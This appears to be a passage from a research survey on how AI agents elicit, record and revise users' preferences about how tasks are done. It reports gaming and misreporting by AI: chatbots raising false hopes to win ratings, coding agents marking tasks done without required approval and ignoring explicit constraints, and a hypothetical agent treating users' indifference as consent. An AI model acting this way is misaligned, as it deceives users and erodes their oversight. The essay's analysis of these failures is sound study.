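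In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a model simulates what the customer would do and what would follow, and the evaluator rates the chatbot only after seeing the result. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims about the product, so raising false hopes doesn't improve the chatbot's rating. A language model replaced the human evaluators during training, but 200 people then tested the chatbots.

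| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Usefulness of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

On the last measure, buying a product without the required feature scored −1 and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable product scored higher the closer its price was to that of the cheapest suitable one. The immediate ratings in the first row barely distinguished a chatbot that misled people from one that helped them, so relying on such ratings is risky.

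The study can't show how to handle preferences that change, because the researchers told participants what to look for and the theory treats preferences as fixed. A system that changed what people wanted could get excellent ratings in hindsight, as the agent that works alone does in the last row of the folder example.

A defender could reply that simulation has an advantage over real hindsight because it shows the owner the likely consequences of both ways of working on the first day, before either has changed the owner. The owner could then correct their predictions while giving each consequence the same weight they originally would have. Their judgement would be only as good as the simulation, though, which could easily leave out rare harms such as a warehouse collision.

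### Serving a role instead of a preference

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that preferences should be the target of alignment at all. A preference ranks one option above another but doesn't include the reason. In their account, people judge options by several values, then trade those values off where they can, and only then decide. An agent given only the rule "ask before every change" can't tell which values lie behind it, or what the owner would therefore want in a situation the rule doesn't cover.

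Tan and colleagues consider informed preferences a partial solution. These work when people's preferences change because they have learned something. But preferences also change through drift, by choice, or because of oppressive or addictive surroundings, and then the later preference is no better informed than the earlier one. Tan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant. It would admit uncertainty about what the person wants, leave hard choices to them, let their values develop without manipulating them, and respect other people.

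This invites paternalism. Tan and colleagues say that a person's values can take priority over their immediate requests, and an assistant could use that as a reason to refuse Alice her burger for ever. They would reply that respect for autonomy is part of the standard, and that everyone with a stake should help set it. The standard rules out soothing Alice's worries about her health to make her easier to satisfy, though it doesn't settle what she should eat.

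Comparing the agent to a good human assistant also helps with the folder. An assistant who noticed the owner approving changes without reading them would point this out and offer a better arrangement, rather than carry on as before or quietly stop asking.

### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will change what people want, and try to set limits on how. Their proposal, constructive alignment, has an agent pursue the person's estimated well-being under five conditions:

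- It should not create lasting conflict between a person's short-term wants and deeper commitments.
- The person should endorse the course of events when looking back.
- The agent should not shift preferences too far or too fast.
- It should not increase factual errors that affect what the person wants.
- The less certain it is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

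The second condition has a familiar weakness. Kanwal and Tran assess endorsement from the person's final preferences, so a converted Bob would give his approval. The third condition is the natural reply, because it would reject a conversion that large whatever Bob thought of it later. It compares the person's expected preferences with those they would have under a baseline policy, such as minimal intervention, and adds up the gap over time:

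total influence = gap at step 1 + gap at step 2 + … + gap at the last step

The gap from the baseline must stay below a cap at each step, and the sum of the gaps must stay below a budget. Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits the distance from the baseline, so a sudden jump passes if it is small enough. Adding up the gaps also penalises changes that last. A shift of 0.1 for 100 steps uses as much of the budget as a shift of 1 for 10 steps.

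The measure doesn't distinguish pressure from learning either. If the owner relaxes a rule after discovering that it means forty questions, that may count as influence, just as if the agent had nagged them into it. The condition on factual errors helps by forbidding the agent to mislead the owner about the number of questions, but it doesn't exempt a change based on accurate information from the budget. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge a related problem, that a no-intervention baseline is a poor guide when existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination.

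### A right to be consulted

All these proposals evaluate a run by how good someone thinks it is, but some procedural preferences are about who gets to decide. Suppose an agent has instructions to ask Maria before touching her files, but it goes ahead without asking and puts every file exactly where she would have put it. Breaking the rule did no harm if its only purpose was to prevent mistakes, but if it gave Maria a say over her own work, she lost that say even though the files ended up where she wanted them.

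In the scoring model, a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh any ordinary preference. A right to be consulted instead limits the agent to the runs Maria has agreed to, from which it should pick the best. Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasters valued even a tiny amount of control, but that doesn't show that they considered it a right.

Later approval is a poor substitute for consent. Pettigrew discusses Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's test, which permits steering people's choices if they are happy about it once they know how it was done. Paul and Sunstein found a problem with this test. In their example, a government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push someone into adopting a child. The new parent loves the child and is glad when they learn what happened. The government passes the test, even though it clearly did not respect the person's autonomy.

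The same reasoning limits what an agent may conclude from a successful run. The warehouse participants who relaxed their rules gave evidence of how much delay they would accept to keep them. But if a rule expresses a right, evidence that things go well without it does not give the agent permission to drop it. The person has to waive the right, preferably before the agent stops following the rule. Otherwise an agent could skip the questions, wait until people got used to it, and treat their indifference as consent.

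An owner who wants to be consulted even by a flawless agent may still want fewer questions, because approving forty requests without reading them gives a person little say in what happens. The owner can waive their own right to be asked but not Maria's, which only she can waive.

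## Eliciting preferences by showing behaviour before asking

It is easier to decide whether to waive a rule after seeing how the agent works with and without it. The owner of the shared folder had to choose a rule before seeing any work. A specification pipeline, meaning the steps that turn a person's wishes into an agent's instructions and later revise them, can instead start with two recordings, a plan, or a trial on a few files, followed by questions.

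Roboticists have worked out this idea in the most detail, by inferring weights from people's choices between trajectories.

### Learning weights from comparisons

The person sees two trajectories for the same task and picks one. The software doesn't assume that people always pick the one they value more. It uses a logistic function, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

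probability of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(score(A) − score(B)) ÷ noise scale))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. The larger the noise scale, the larger the difference between scores must be before people choose consistently. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this formula for rankings, in which a person picks the best trajectory, then the best of those that remain, and so on.

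Suppose the owner has told the agent to tidy one subfolder at a time, so that they can follow its work. The software starts by treating it as equally likely that this rule is worth 10 minutes or 40 minutes to the owner. It shows the owner one run that follows the rule and another that jumps between subfolders and finishes 25 minutes sooner. The owner accepts the faster run.

The faster run is better by 15 minutes if the rule is worth 10 minutes, and worse by 15 if the rule is worth 40. With a noise scale of 10 minutes, the owner accepts the faster run with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^−1.5) = 0.82 in the first case and 0.18 in the second. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting belief by the chance of the owner's answer under that belief, then rescales the results to total 100%.

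| Value of the rule | Belief before | Chance of accepting | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 50% | 0.82 | 0.41 | 82% |
| 40 minutes | 50% | 0.18 | 0.09 | 18% |

If the owner accepted the same trade again, the belief in "10 minutes" would rise to 95%, while a refusal would return it to 50%. An accidental click therefore does limited damage, whereas in the warehouse study it could permanently loosen a rule.

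But the result depends on the noise scale. If the owner's choices were noisier, with a scale of 30 minutes, the same acceptance would raise the belief to only 62%.

A single comparison provides little information, as Bıyık points out, so the software tries to choose the pair whose answer will be most informative. Researchers measure this information in bits, and an answer that settled the choice between 10 and 40 minutes would provide 1 bit. At the start, the comparison that saves 25 minutes provides 0.31 bits on average. One that saves 60 minutes provides only 0.05, because the owner would probably accept it in either case.

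### Informative questions and visible progress

The most informative questions compare trajectories that the software currently scores as equal, because the answer breaks the tie. As the software's estimate improves, the person also finds these trajectories about equally good, and usually mediocre, so the robot can seem to be learning nothing. *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2024) simulated 100 people who each ranked four trajectories 30 times. With eight features, the trajectories chosen to be informative scored about zero throughout, on a scale from −1 to 1, although the software was learning the weights each person gave the features well.

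The proposed alternative, CMA-ES-IG, adapts an older search method called CMA-ES. Both methods draw new candidates from around the trajectories the person has ranked highly, so the options improve. CMA-ES-IG also sorts the candidates into clusters and shows the middle of each, so the options look different and are easier to rank. In the same simulation, CMA-ES-IG's trajectories scored 0.75 on average.

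In the later paper, 14 people aged 19 to 32 used all three methods. They taught a robot arm how to hand them a marker, a cup or a spoon, and taught a small tabletop robot gestures for happiness, sadness and anger.

| Method | Robot seemed to adapt (0–8) | Ease of use (0–8) | Average rank (2 = best, 0 = worst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most informative questions | 4.48 | 5.13 | 0.63 |
| CMA-ES | 4.69 | 4.87 | 0.89 |
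| CMA-ES-IG | 5.18 | 5.50 | 1.48 |

These ratings measure how people experienced the teaching. The study couldn't measure how accurately the robot learned, because nobody knew the participants' true preferences. In a simulation with four features, the method that people liked least was the most accurate. However, simulated people never stop early or answer carelessly, as real people may when they see no progress.

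### When answering changes the person

Like the warehouse software, all these methods assume fixed weights and a complete list of features. Suppose the owner at first values the one-subfolder rule at 40 minutes and refuses the faster run five times. The rule comes to matter less to them as they watch, and they accept the faster run the next four times. The software counts all nine answers equally, so the four acceptances cancel four of the refusals, and it still assigns an 82% probability to the rule being worth 40 minutes.

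Bıyık also develops comparison questions for rewards that change over time, based on a model of how those rewards change. The model must describe the right kind of change, and it is hard to specify in advance how the questions themselves will affect the person answering them.

As a simpler repair, researchers could give people a few practice rounds before their answers count, so that most of the surprise has passed by then. Returning users in the warehouse study had less to correct the second time, which hints that this might work. But practice takes time and patience, and the practice examples may shape the preference that the later questions measure.

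Repeating questions can show how noisy a person's answers are and whether they are drifting. In the example, an owner whose preferences haven't changed would answer the same question differently about 30% of the time with a noise scale of 10 minutes, and 47% of the time with a scale of 30. Telling these two scales apart for one person would take dozens of repeats, and the person would probably start to remember their answers.

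The software could also discount old answers. If each answer loses 30% of its weight with every new one, the owner's last four acceptances outweigh the five refusals, and the belief in "10 minutes" rises to 94%. But this discounts good evidence too, so even after a hundred acceptances, two accidental refusals in a row would bring the belief down to just under 50%.

None of this helps if a feature such as broken links is missing from the list, because the software then treats a clear preference as noise. People often notice such things while they are judging, as the studies of criteria drift found, so the screen should let them add a feature. Longer lists need more answers, though. In the later simulations by Dennler and colleagues, the match between estimated and true weights, averaged over 30 rankings, fell from 0.93 with four features to 0.37 with 32 when the software asked the most informative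 questions. With CMA-ES-IG it fell from 0.88 to 0.52. (A perfect match scores 1.)

### Improving what the robot shows

People who dislike both options may still know how to improve one of them. In coactive feedback, the robot proposes a trajectory and the person either accepts it or returns a slightly better one. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) let people give a better trajectory by picking one from a ranked list, moving the robot's arm by hand, or dragging a point of its path on a screen.

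The software then adds the features of the improved trajectory to the weights and subtracts those of the original. Suppose every weight starts at zero, and the robot carries a bowl of water past a laptop on a path with a closeness of 8 and a tilt of 2. The person drags the path away, which reduces the closeness to 3 and leaves the tilt at 2. The weight on closeness becomes 3 − 8 = −5, and the weight on tilt stays at zero. Next time, the robot will favour paths further from the laptop.

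The person doesn't need to know the best path. Jain and colleagues prove an upper limit on the robot's average shortfall from the best path that shrinks in proportion to 1 ÷ (α√T), where T is the number of rounds and α is the share of the gap between the proposed path and the best one that a correction closes on average. Someone whose corrections close a quarter of the gap instead of half therefore needs four times as many rounds for the same guarantee.

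In tests on grocery checkout tasks, the researchers compared coactive feedback with rules written in advance, such as keeping a glass of water upright. Experts had rated the available trajectories from 1 to 5. With the hand-written rules, the robot's first choice earned an average of 57% of the best available rating. With coactive feedback, it averaged 89% over 20 rounds. The researchers wrote the rules themselves, so a user's own rules might have done better or worse. Some preferences, such as not carrying heavy objects over fragile ones, were also hard to write down.

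Five students then trained a checkout robot on ten tasks, working on each task until they were satisfied. They needed about three selections from the list and two corrections by hand per task, which took 5.5 minutes on average. Afterwards, they rated their own trajectories and one another's. Two of the five rated the others' trajectories higher on average than their own (4.0 against 3.8, and 3.7 against 3.0). With so few people this may be chance, but it is a reason to doubt that people have found what they like best when they stop correcting.

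Coactive feedback also assumes a fixed hidden score and a fixed list of features. If someone moves the arm because its motor is too loud near their ear, and noise isn't on the list, the software will attribute the correction to distance or height.

### What a plan reveals and what a run reveals

An agent that works with files or code can show a plan before it starts. In *Cocoa* (2024), the agent drafts a plan inside a document, and the person edits the steps and chooses which ones to do themselves. *Magentic-UI* (2025) justifies such systems on the grounds that effort at the start should save effort later and make success more likely.

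*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 24 spreadsheet users. Each person did one task with an agent that began work immediately and a similar task with an agent that first asked questions and showed a short plan. The tasks included making a household budget and choosing a film from a list. The researchers recorded when people first mentioned each requirement.

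| When a new requirement came up | With planning | Without planning |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | 46% | 64% |
| In answer to the agent's question | 37% | 1% |
| After seeing the plan | 7% | – |
| After seeing changes to the spreadsheet | 10% | 35% |

People mentioned about the same number of new requirements either way (6.5 and 6.4), so planning mostly led them to mention requirements earlier. The questions drew out more of these early requirements than the plan did, and only ten of the 24 people changed the plan. After the questions and the plan, people still mentioned an average of 0.65 new requirements once they saw the spreadsheet change. Better questions might have brought out some of these, so the figure may overstate how many requirements only a run can reveal. Most of the requirements concerned what the spreadsheet should contain, and people may find it harder to foresee objections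 to how the work is done.

Plans can draw out more preferences when people can respond to each part separately. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) had 16 developers review plans for changes to a bookmark manager, once in a coding agent's ordinary planning mode and once in a system that displayed the agent's assumptions, decisions and tests as separate items. With the new system, participants made 15 requests about how the software should behave, compared with seven in the ordinary mode, and 20 about tests or evidence, compared with six. One participant asked for deleted bookmarks to stay in the trash for 30 days, with a display of the days remaining.

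But a plan only shows what the agent intends to do. Felder and colleagues had agents carry out all the accepted plans, and the agents followed 42 of the 51 requests that could be checked in the results. One agent stopped before the planned web and mobile work, yet its code passed every test of the required behaviour. A plan can also rest on a false premise. A developer interviewed for the same project described a plan that relied on a connection the company's network didn't allow. This restriction was recorded deep in another team's wiki.

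Participants never saw the finished code, so we can't know from this study what they would have objected to after a run. There is reason for caution about their approval, because they were more willing to let the agent carry out the plans they had reviewed in the new system (3.88 against 3.38 out of 5) but did not score significantly better on a quiz about the plans and the code. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reported a similar result for a display of an agent's requirements and assumptions, which helped people find errors faster and made them more confident but not meaningfully more accurate. Felder and colleagues also cite *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) for the finding that plausible plans can increase misplaced trust.

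Watching an agent do a task gives people more to react to than a description does, including delays, interruptions and mistakes. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), people who had experienced a failure rated it as more noticeable than did people who thought it plausible but had not experienced it. People may learn something from experience that they can't learn from a description. The difference may also come from selection, because people who never noticed a failure would not report having experienced it.

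People also miss things when they watch a run. Participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* overlooked small but important errors in a step-by-step display, and *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that people often stop supervising effectively without realising it.

### Trying a small part first

Having the agent do part of the task first combines some advantages of a plan and a full run. The spreadsheet users could tell the agent to carry out only the first few steps of its plan, and six of the 24 did. The folder's owner could have the agent tidy copies of 20 files, then decide on the rules for the other 380.

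For that trial, the agent should choose some files that have links pointing to them, some that belong to colleagues, and any it isn't sure how to handle. A random selection could easily miss these. If one file in a hundred has a link pointing to it, the chance that 20 random files include at least one such file is only 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰).

A short trial also understates burdens that grow with repetition. Someone who doesn't mind two questions about 20 files may hate 40 questions about 400, so when the agent asks whether to keep the rule, it should say how many questions to expect in total.

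### Pausing at a choice

Some choices appear only partway through a task. Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Morae* with blind and low-vision people, who often can't see what an agent passes over. In a week-long field study, four people gave a web agent hundreds of tasks. One asked for the cheapest sparkling water, and the agent picked one of several equally cheap products without mentioning the other flavours. The researchers later discussed such cases with the participants, who had been unaware of the alternatives in 95% of them.

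The researchers then built Morae, an agent that checks at each step whether several options fit the request or whether the person has left out something important. If so, it collects the details the person needs to make an informed choice, then pauses and shows the options. Ten other blind or low-vision people compared Morae with TaxyAI, the kind of agent used in the field study, and with OpenAI's Operator.

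| Average per person | Morae | Operator | TaxyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched their preferences | 4.03 | 2.98 | 1.92 |
| Tasks completed | 5.50 | 3.90 | 2.60 |
| Time per task (seconds) | 129 | 87 | 56 |

All ten participants preferred Morae, even though it took about 50% longer than Operator. Their choices also varied more from person to person with Morae, which suggests that the other agents had been giving different people the same results.

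The benefit depends on pausing at the right moment. In a separate test on 256 tasks, about 40% of Morae's pauses were unnecessary or too early, and it missed about 30% of the pauses it should have made. It did better than Operator on tasks that needed a pause (66% success against 51%) but worse on those that didn't (45% against 56%). One participant wanted users to be able to set how often the agent paused. This is also a procedural preference, and people may need to experience the pauses before they can say how often they want them.

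The user study drew its tasks from the same test set, so it may overstate how often a pause helps in everyday use. Sighted people might also notice more of the alternatives on their own, although the person whose agent put four croissants in the basket did not notice them.

### When showing costs too much

The review loop in the *Waypoint* study took 18.0 minutes on average, compared with 8.2 in the ordinary planning mode. If a misguided implementation wastes an hour, the longer review saves time overall only if it prevents one at least once in about every six uses. One participant said they would use the new system for a new feature and the ordinary mode for a small bug fix. Full runs can also be expensive. A developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) reviews the plan before the agent "goes off and does a ton of work" and uses up paid computing.

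When work is quick and reversible, it may be best to let the agent act first and then react to the result. Five of the ten developers whom Felder and colleagues interviewed had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect it later. Accepting a plan this way is reasonable for a draft in a separate copy, but not for a payment, a sent email or a permanent deletion. In those cases, the agent should show the draft and pause before the irreversible step.

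A simulator can replace a dangerous demonstration. Jain and colleagues had people view the robot's early proposals on a screen, because an untrained robot might carry a bowl of water over someone's head. But even a good simulator will rarely show a harm as uncommon as the warehouse collision, so the pipeline has to warn people of such risks and prompt them to set a limit beforehand. A trial on Maria's files also requires her consent first.

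### How the examples steer

Whoever chooses the examples influences people's answers, much as showing viewers a score moved their ratings towards it. The spreadsheet users answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions, and most accepted its first plan unchanged. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the agent's view of what mattered may therefore have strongly influenced the results. But they found little difference between the spreadsheets made with and without planning, so the questions may have covered only what people or the agent would have included anyway.

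Methods that show people more of what they already liked have a different risk, which is that people may never see an option they would have preferred. CMA-ES-IG draws its candidates from near earlier favourites, so someone who happens to favour slow handovers in the first round may see few fast ones later. They would experience this as steady improvement even if they would have preferred a faster handover.

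Jain and colleagues' planner tended to produce similar paths, so they placed virtual obstacles across the ones it had already found to make it look for others. A software agent could similarly include one run that differs from those its owner has been choosing. For example, an owner who has been choosing runs with few questions could see one with many. The developer could also randomly vary which run people see first. If people who start with the cautious run end up with stricter rules than those who start with the fast one, the order of the examples has shaped the rules, and asking more questions in the same order won't correct that.

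## Recording and revising preferences during and after a run

Even a well-planned trial leaves some preferences undiscovered, so people will keep stating new ones while the agent works. Suppose the agent is halfway through a second folder when the owner writes, "Don't archive anything." The agent should stop archiving immediately, and may also need to restore the files it has already archived. Later, someone has to decide whether the rule applies to a third folder, and notice if it stops making sense.

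### Obeying a change partway through a task

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested whether web agents can handle changes to a request during a run. Their benchmark, InterruptBench, has 165 tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop, a forum and a map. A language model turned each task into a faulty first request and a later message correcting it, and the researchers checked the results by hand. The later message could be an addition, which supplies a missing detail; a revision, which corrects a wrong one; or a retraction, which drops a requirement. It normally arrived 60% of the way through the run that the first request would have produced.

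| Share of tasks completed correctly | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 54% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 41% | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 37% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% | 26% | 30% |
| Qwen3 | 27% | 26% | 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% | 18% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 without the message | 13% | 2% | 30% |

The bottom row shows that the messages helped, especially the revisions. It also shows a weakness in the retraction tasks, which come closest to relaxing a rule. The design required every message to be essential, but Opus completed 30% of these tasks without receiving the retraction, so some of the dropped requirements probably made no difference.

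Opus failed some tasks after an addition to the request. No agent in the study received the complete request at the start, so we can't tell how many of those tasks Opus would have failed anyway. The models also date from 2025, and current ones probably do better.

Obeying a change can require an agent to correct what it did before the change. In one failed run, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the journey started at Randyland. The agent left the old starting point in the route form, so it reported times for the wrong journey. An agent makes the same mistake if it agrees not to archive anything but leaves twelve files it archived earlier in the archive.

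Opus did better when the message came late, completing 47% of tasks when interrupted a fifth of the way through and 57% at four fifths. Zou and colleagues report that smaller models get worse with late interruptions, but their results for Haiku and DeepSeek are identical on every website at three of the four interruption points. That looks like a copying error, so the claim about smaller models needs checking.

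All these messages changed the content of the task. None was an instruction to an agent to ask more often or use a different method, so the benchmark is only indirect evidence about people's preferences for how a task is done.

### New preferences and repeated ones

Records of real work show how often people correct agents, but they make it hard to tell why. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who agreed to publish their conversations with coding agents. Users pushed back against the agent's work in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. Claude Code stopped to ask a question in only 1.4% of turns, so users made most of their corrections without being asked.

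Users often interrupted the agent after seeing a plan. The action that ends Claude Code's planning made up 0.1% of all agent actions but was the last action before 14.7% of interruptions. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that people reject plans far more often than single commands.

A language model also sorted the sessions by the user's behaviour. "Expert nitpickers" keep the same goal and correct how the agent pursues it, while "mind changers" change the goal. Expert nitpickers were the most common type, accounting for 36.7% of the sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all the code. Mind changers accounted for 4.6% of those sessions and 8.0% of the others.

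It would be a mistake to conclude that people seldom change their procedural preferences. The classifier's instructions define mind changing as a change in what the user wants built. The owner who drops "ask before every change" but still wants a tidy folder has changed only the how, and would probably count as a nitpicker. (The classifier also agreed with the researchers' own labels in only 69 of 100 sessions.)

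The pushback figure also mixes old and new preferences. Its category for corrections includes both repeated instructions ("I said X not Y") and replaced ones ("on second thought, skip the tests").

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, come closer to separating them. They analysed 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from an earlier release of SWE-chat, and found 16,118 episodes in which a user's complaint showed that the agent had gone wrong. In 38% of these episodes, the agent had broken an explicit constraint. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after users had told them not to, and others marked tasks as done without the approval users had required.

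Forgetting seems to explain few of these failures. The analysis attributes 36% of all episodes to an agent not following an instruction it had clearly received, and only 4% to losing earlier context. But the first category includes episodes that fit no other cause, so some may involve forgetting. The software used to classify causes agreed with human experts in 72 of 100 cases.

Another 15% of episodes involved an ambiguous or incomplete request. These episodes are the most likely to include requirements that people noticed only when they saw the work, though some users will have left out a detail because they thought it was obvious. The analysis can't measure how often people actually change their minds. An agent that does what it was told hasn't failed, even if the user then wants something else, so many such cases would not be counted.

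Tang and colleagues also summarise an earlier study of 11,579 editor sessions, which found that developers rarely specify a task fully at the start. They refine it turn by turn and often change direction when they see what the agent produces. This fits the evidence on criteria drift, but a developer who first states a requirement in the eighth message may have known it all along and found it easier to mention when it became relevant.

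The folder's agent should check its records before adding anything. If the owner writes "Ask before you delete things!" and that rule is already there, the agent should leave the record unchanged and start following the rule. Storing the complaint as a new, stricter rule would misrepresent the owner, whose preference hasn't changed.

### Rules that outlast the session

Many coding agents read a file of standing instructions at the start of each session. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Ghalaty, 2026) describes a team at Microsoft that used such a file to preserve corrections. When a reviewer caught a mistake that might recur, an engineer added a rule against it to the file. The file grew from five behavioural rules to 18 in four weeks. One procedural rule was never to commit code without the user's approval.

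Aggarwal and Ghalaty tracked nine kinds of mistake and saw none of them again in 74 "exposures". The evidence is weaker than that number suggests because it comes from only 11 sessions. They counted every session after they added a rule as an exposure for that rule, whether or not the agent had an opportunity to make the mistake, so a rule from the first session has ten. An agent that broke a rule in a quarter of sessions would still have a 6% chance of getting through ten without a violation (0.75¹⁰). They also acknowledge that they did not compare the agent with one that lacked the file.

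Saving a rule in a file makes it available to the next session and to other agents that read the file. Agents may still not follow it, since many of the constraints they broke in Tang and colleagues' sessions were explicit.

The team rarely removed rules, and Aggarwal and Ghalaty make steady growth of the rule set a design principle. That suits most of their examples, such as a faulty logical condition in a program, which will still be faulty next year. It suits personal preferences less well, because someone who wants forty questions in March may not want them in June. Even the technical rules needed revision. The agent had one rule to always close certain resources after use and a later rule never to close a particular kind, so the team narrowed the scope of the first.

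### How a rule becomes outdated

When people's circumstances change, their preferences can change too, without anyone telling the agent. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who enjoys Socratic discussion but comes to prefer direct advice after becoming a chief executive. She mentions the new job but doesn't say that her preference has changed.

The researchers surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks to find out how often this happens. Each time, participants described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, named six preferences it might affect, and rated those preferences on a seven-point scale. They rated the same preferences again at the next survey. After 17.5% of the 470 planned events that took place or were underway, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points.

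The figure depends heavily on the threshold. It would be 45.7% for moves of two points or more and 6.6% for moves of four or more. It also lacks a baseline, because the calculation leaves out events that people delayed or cancelled. If each rating had a 13% chance of moving three points even when nothing happened, the chance that none of the six moved would be 0.87⁶, or 43%, and the chance that exactly one moved would be 39%. Two or more would then move in about 18% of cases, which is the observed rate.

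Noise of that size may be unrealistic, but confirming that would require a comparison. The delayed and cancelled events could provide one, since participants also rated the preferences tied to those events. Asking people to name the preferences an event might affect could also have encouraged them to report a change. 87% of the participants worked in data annotation or AI training, so they were not a representative sample of the public.

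Participants also predicted their own ratings for each later survey. Economists have found that people overestimate how closely their future tastes will resemble their present ones, an error called projection bias. Li and colleagues suggest using the forecasts to test for this bias, but they use only the ratings to set up their benchmark. It is therefore still unclear how far ahead a person can usefully write a rule.

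The benchmark contains 4,245 questions about simulated users, each with six months of conversation history. A model has to choose which of five replies suits the user's current preference. If the preference has changed, one of the wrong replies usually suits the old preference. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% correctly. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, which is possible because the researchers kept only questions that five models had got wrong without the history.

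When they answered wrongly, all 25 models chose the outdated preference slightly more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly (29.2% of wrong answers on average, compared with 25%). They also did almost as badly on preferences that had never changed (27.9% correct) as on those that had (25.1%). Most of the difficulty is therefore in working out what the user wants at all, and outdated preferences add a little more.

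A smaller test with two newer models, on 200 questions, is more useful for designing a record.

| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The same, plus one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| Its own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Plainly stating the new preference helped, but removing irrelevant material didn't. The models' own notes made things worse, even though the models were instructed to record any changed preferences.

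A new job is a good reason to ask a person whether an old rule still suits them, but these findings don't justify rewriting their preferences after every major event. Even if we take the 17.5% at face value, more than four in five events brought no change of that kind.

### Why a moving average reacts badly to a reversal

Software often keeps preferences up to date with an exponential moving average, which combines the old estimate with the latest answer:

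new estimate = (1 − a) × old estimate + a × latest answer

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the estimate changes. Suppose 1 means "ask before renaming a file", 0 means "don't ask", and the agent asks whenever its estimate is above 0.5. The owner has always wanted to be asked, so the estimate is 1. Today they tell the agent to stop. With a = 0.2, the estimate falls to 0.80. If they repeat the instruction each time the agent asks, it falls to 0.64, 0.51 and then 0.41, so the agent stops asking only after the fourth instruction.

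A larger a makes the agent respond faster to real changes of preference, but also to mistaken inputs. With a = 0.6, one instruction brings the estimate down to 0.4, but so does one accidental click. The rule can't treat a real change of preference differently from a slip because it stores only one number. Averaging works better for quantities that drift slowly and that people report imprecisely, such as a comfortable following distance in a car.

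An alternative is to compare the two explanations directly. Suppose the owner clicks the wrong answer 5% of the time, and has a 2% chance of changing their mind before any given answer. After one click that contradicts the old preference, the probability that they have changed their mind is:

(0.02 × 0.95) ÷ (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 28%

After a second contrary click in a row, the probability that the owner's preference has changed rises to 89%. One contrary click is therefore a reason to ask the owner, and two in a row are good evidence of a change. But the calculation assumes that slips are independent, and an owner who has stopped reading will make the same slip repeatedly.

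Nobody types a sentence such as "stop asking about renames" by accident, as they might click a button, so the agent should replace the old rule at once. It can then find out whether the owner meant only this folder or every folder.

### A format for the record

Aggarwal and Ghalaty's rules have fields for scope, rationale, date and the review comment that prompted them, but no statement of when to reconsider them. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) includes something similar in a simulator of coding-agent users. The software goes through a recorded session and lists what the user wanted, the criteria for satisfying each wish, and the conditions under which the user raised or dropped it. For instance, the simulated user might object to an early commit, but only if the new agent makes one.

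The following proposed format combines these ideas with a field for what the person had seen. Nobody has tested it. The entries are for the owner's two rules.

| Field | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rule, in the owner's words | "Ask before every change" | "Only ask before deletions" |
| Scope | All files in this folder | The owner's own files in shared folders |
| What the owner had seen | No run; expected about five questions | One run with forty questions, fewer than two dozen of them read; no check for broken links |
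| Date | 2 March, before the run | 2 March, after the run |
| What would reopen it | More than ten questions in one run | A broken link, a misfiled document or a new version of the agent |

The choice-blindness experiments and the poor notes that models took in *HorizonBench* are both reasons to keep the owner's own words. An agent can add its interpretation beside them, but the owner should check it. When Kim and colleagues checked their simulated users for errors, they found that 52% of the replays contained a request for extra work that the real user had never made.

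The third field records how much evidence supports a rule. The owner's second rule is based on a single run that they only half watched, so it deserves less confidence than the same rule would after ten runs. What people have seen can strongly affect their preferences. Kim and colleagues also had 16 people rank three coding agents, then read simulated replays of their own past sessions with each agent. Fourteen changed their ranking, and ten changed their first choice. Some of these changes may be noise, since no comparison group ranked the agents twice without reading anything.

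A condition for reopening a rule is usually better than a fixed expiry date, which can end a rule that still matters or keep one for weeks after the reason for it has gone. But the agent has to be able to detect the condition. "A broken link" works only if something checks the links, and "when the owner feels differently" is useless. When the agent can't detect the condition, setting a date to ask again is a reasonable fallback.

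### Tightening at once and loosening later

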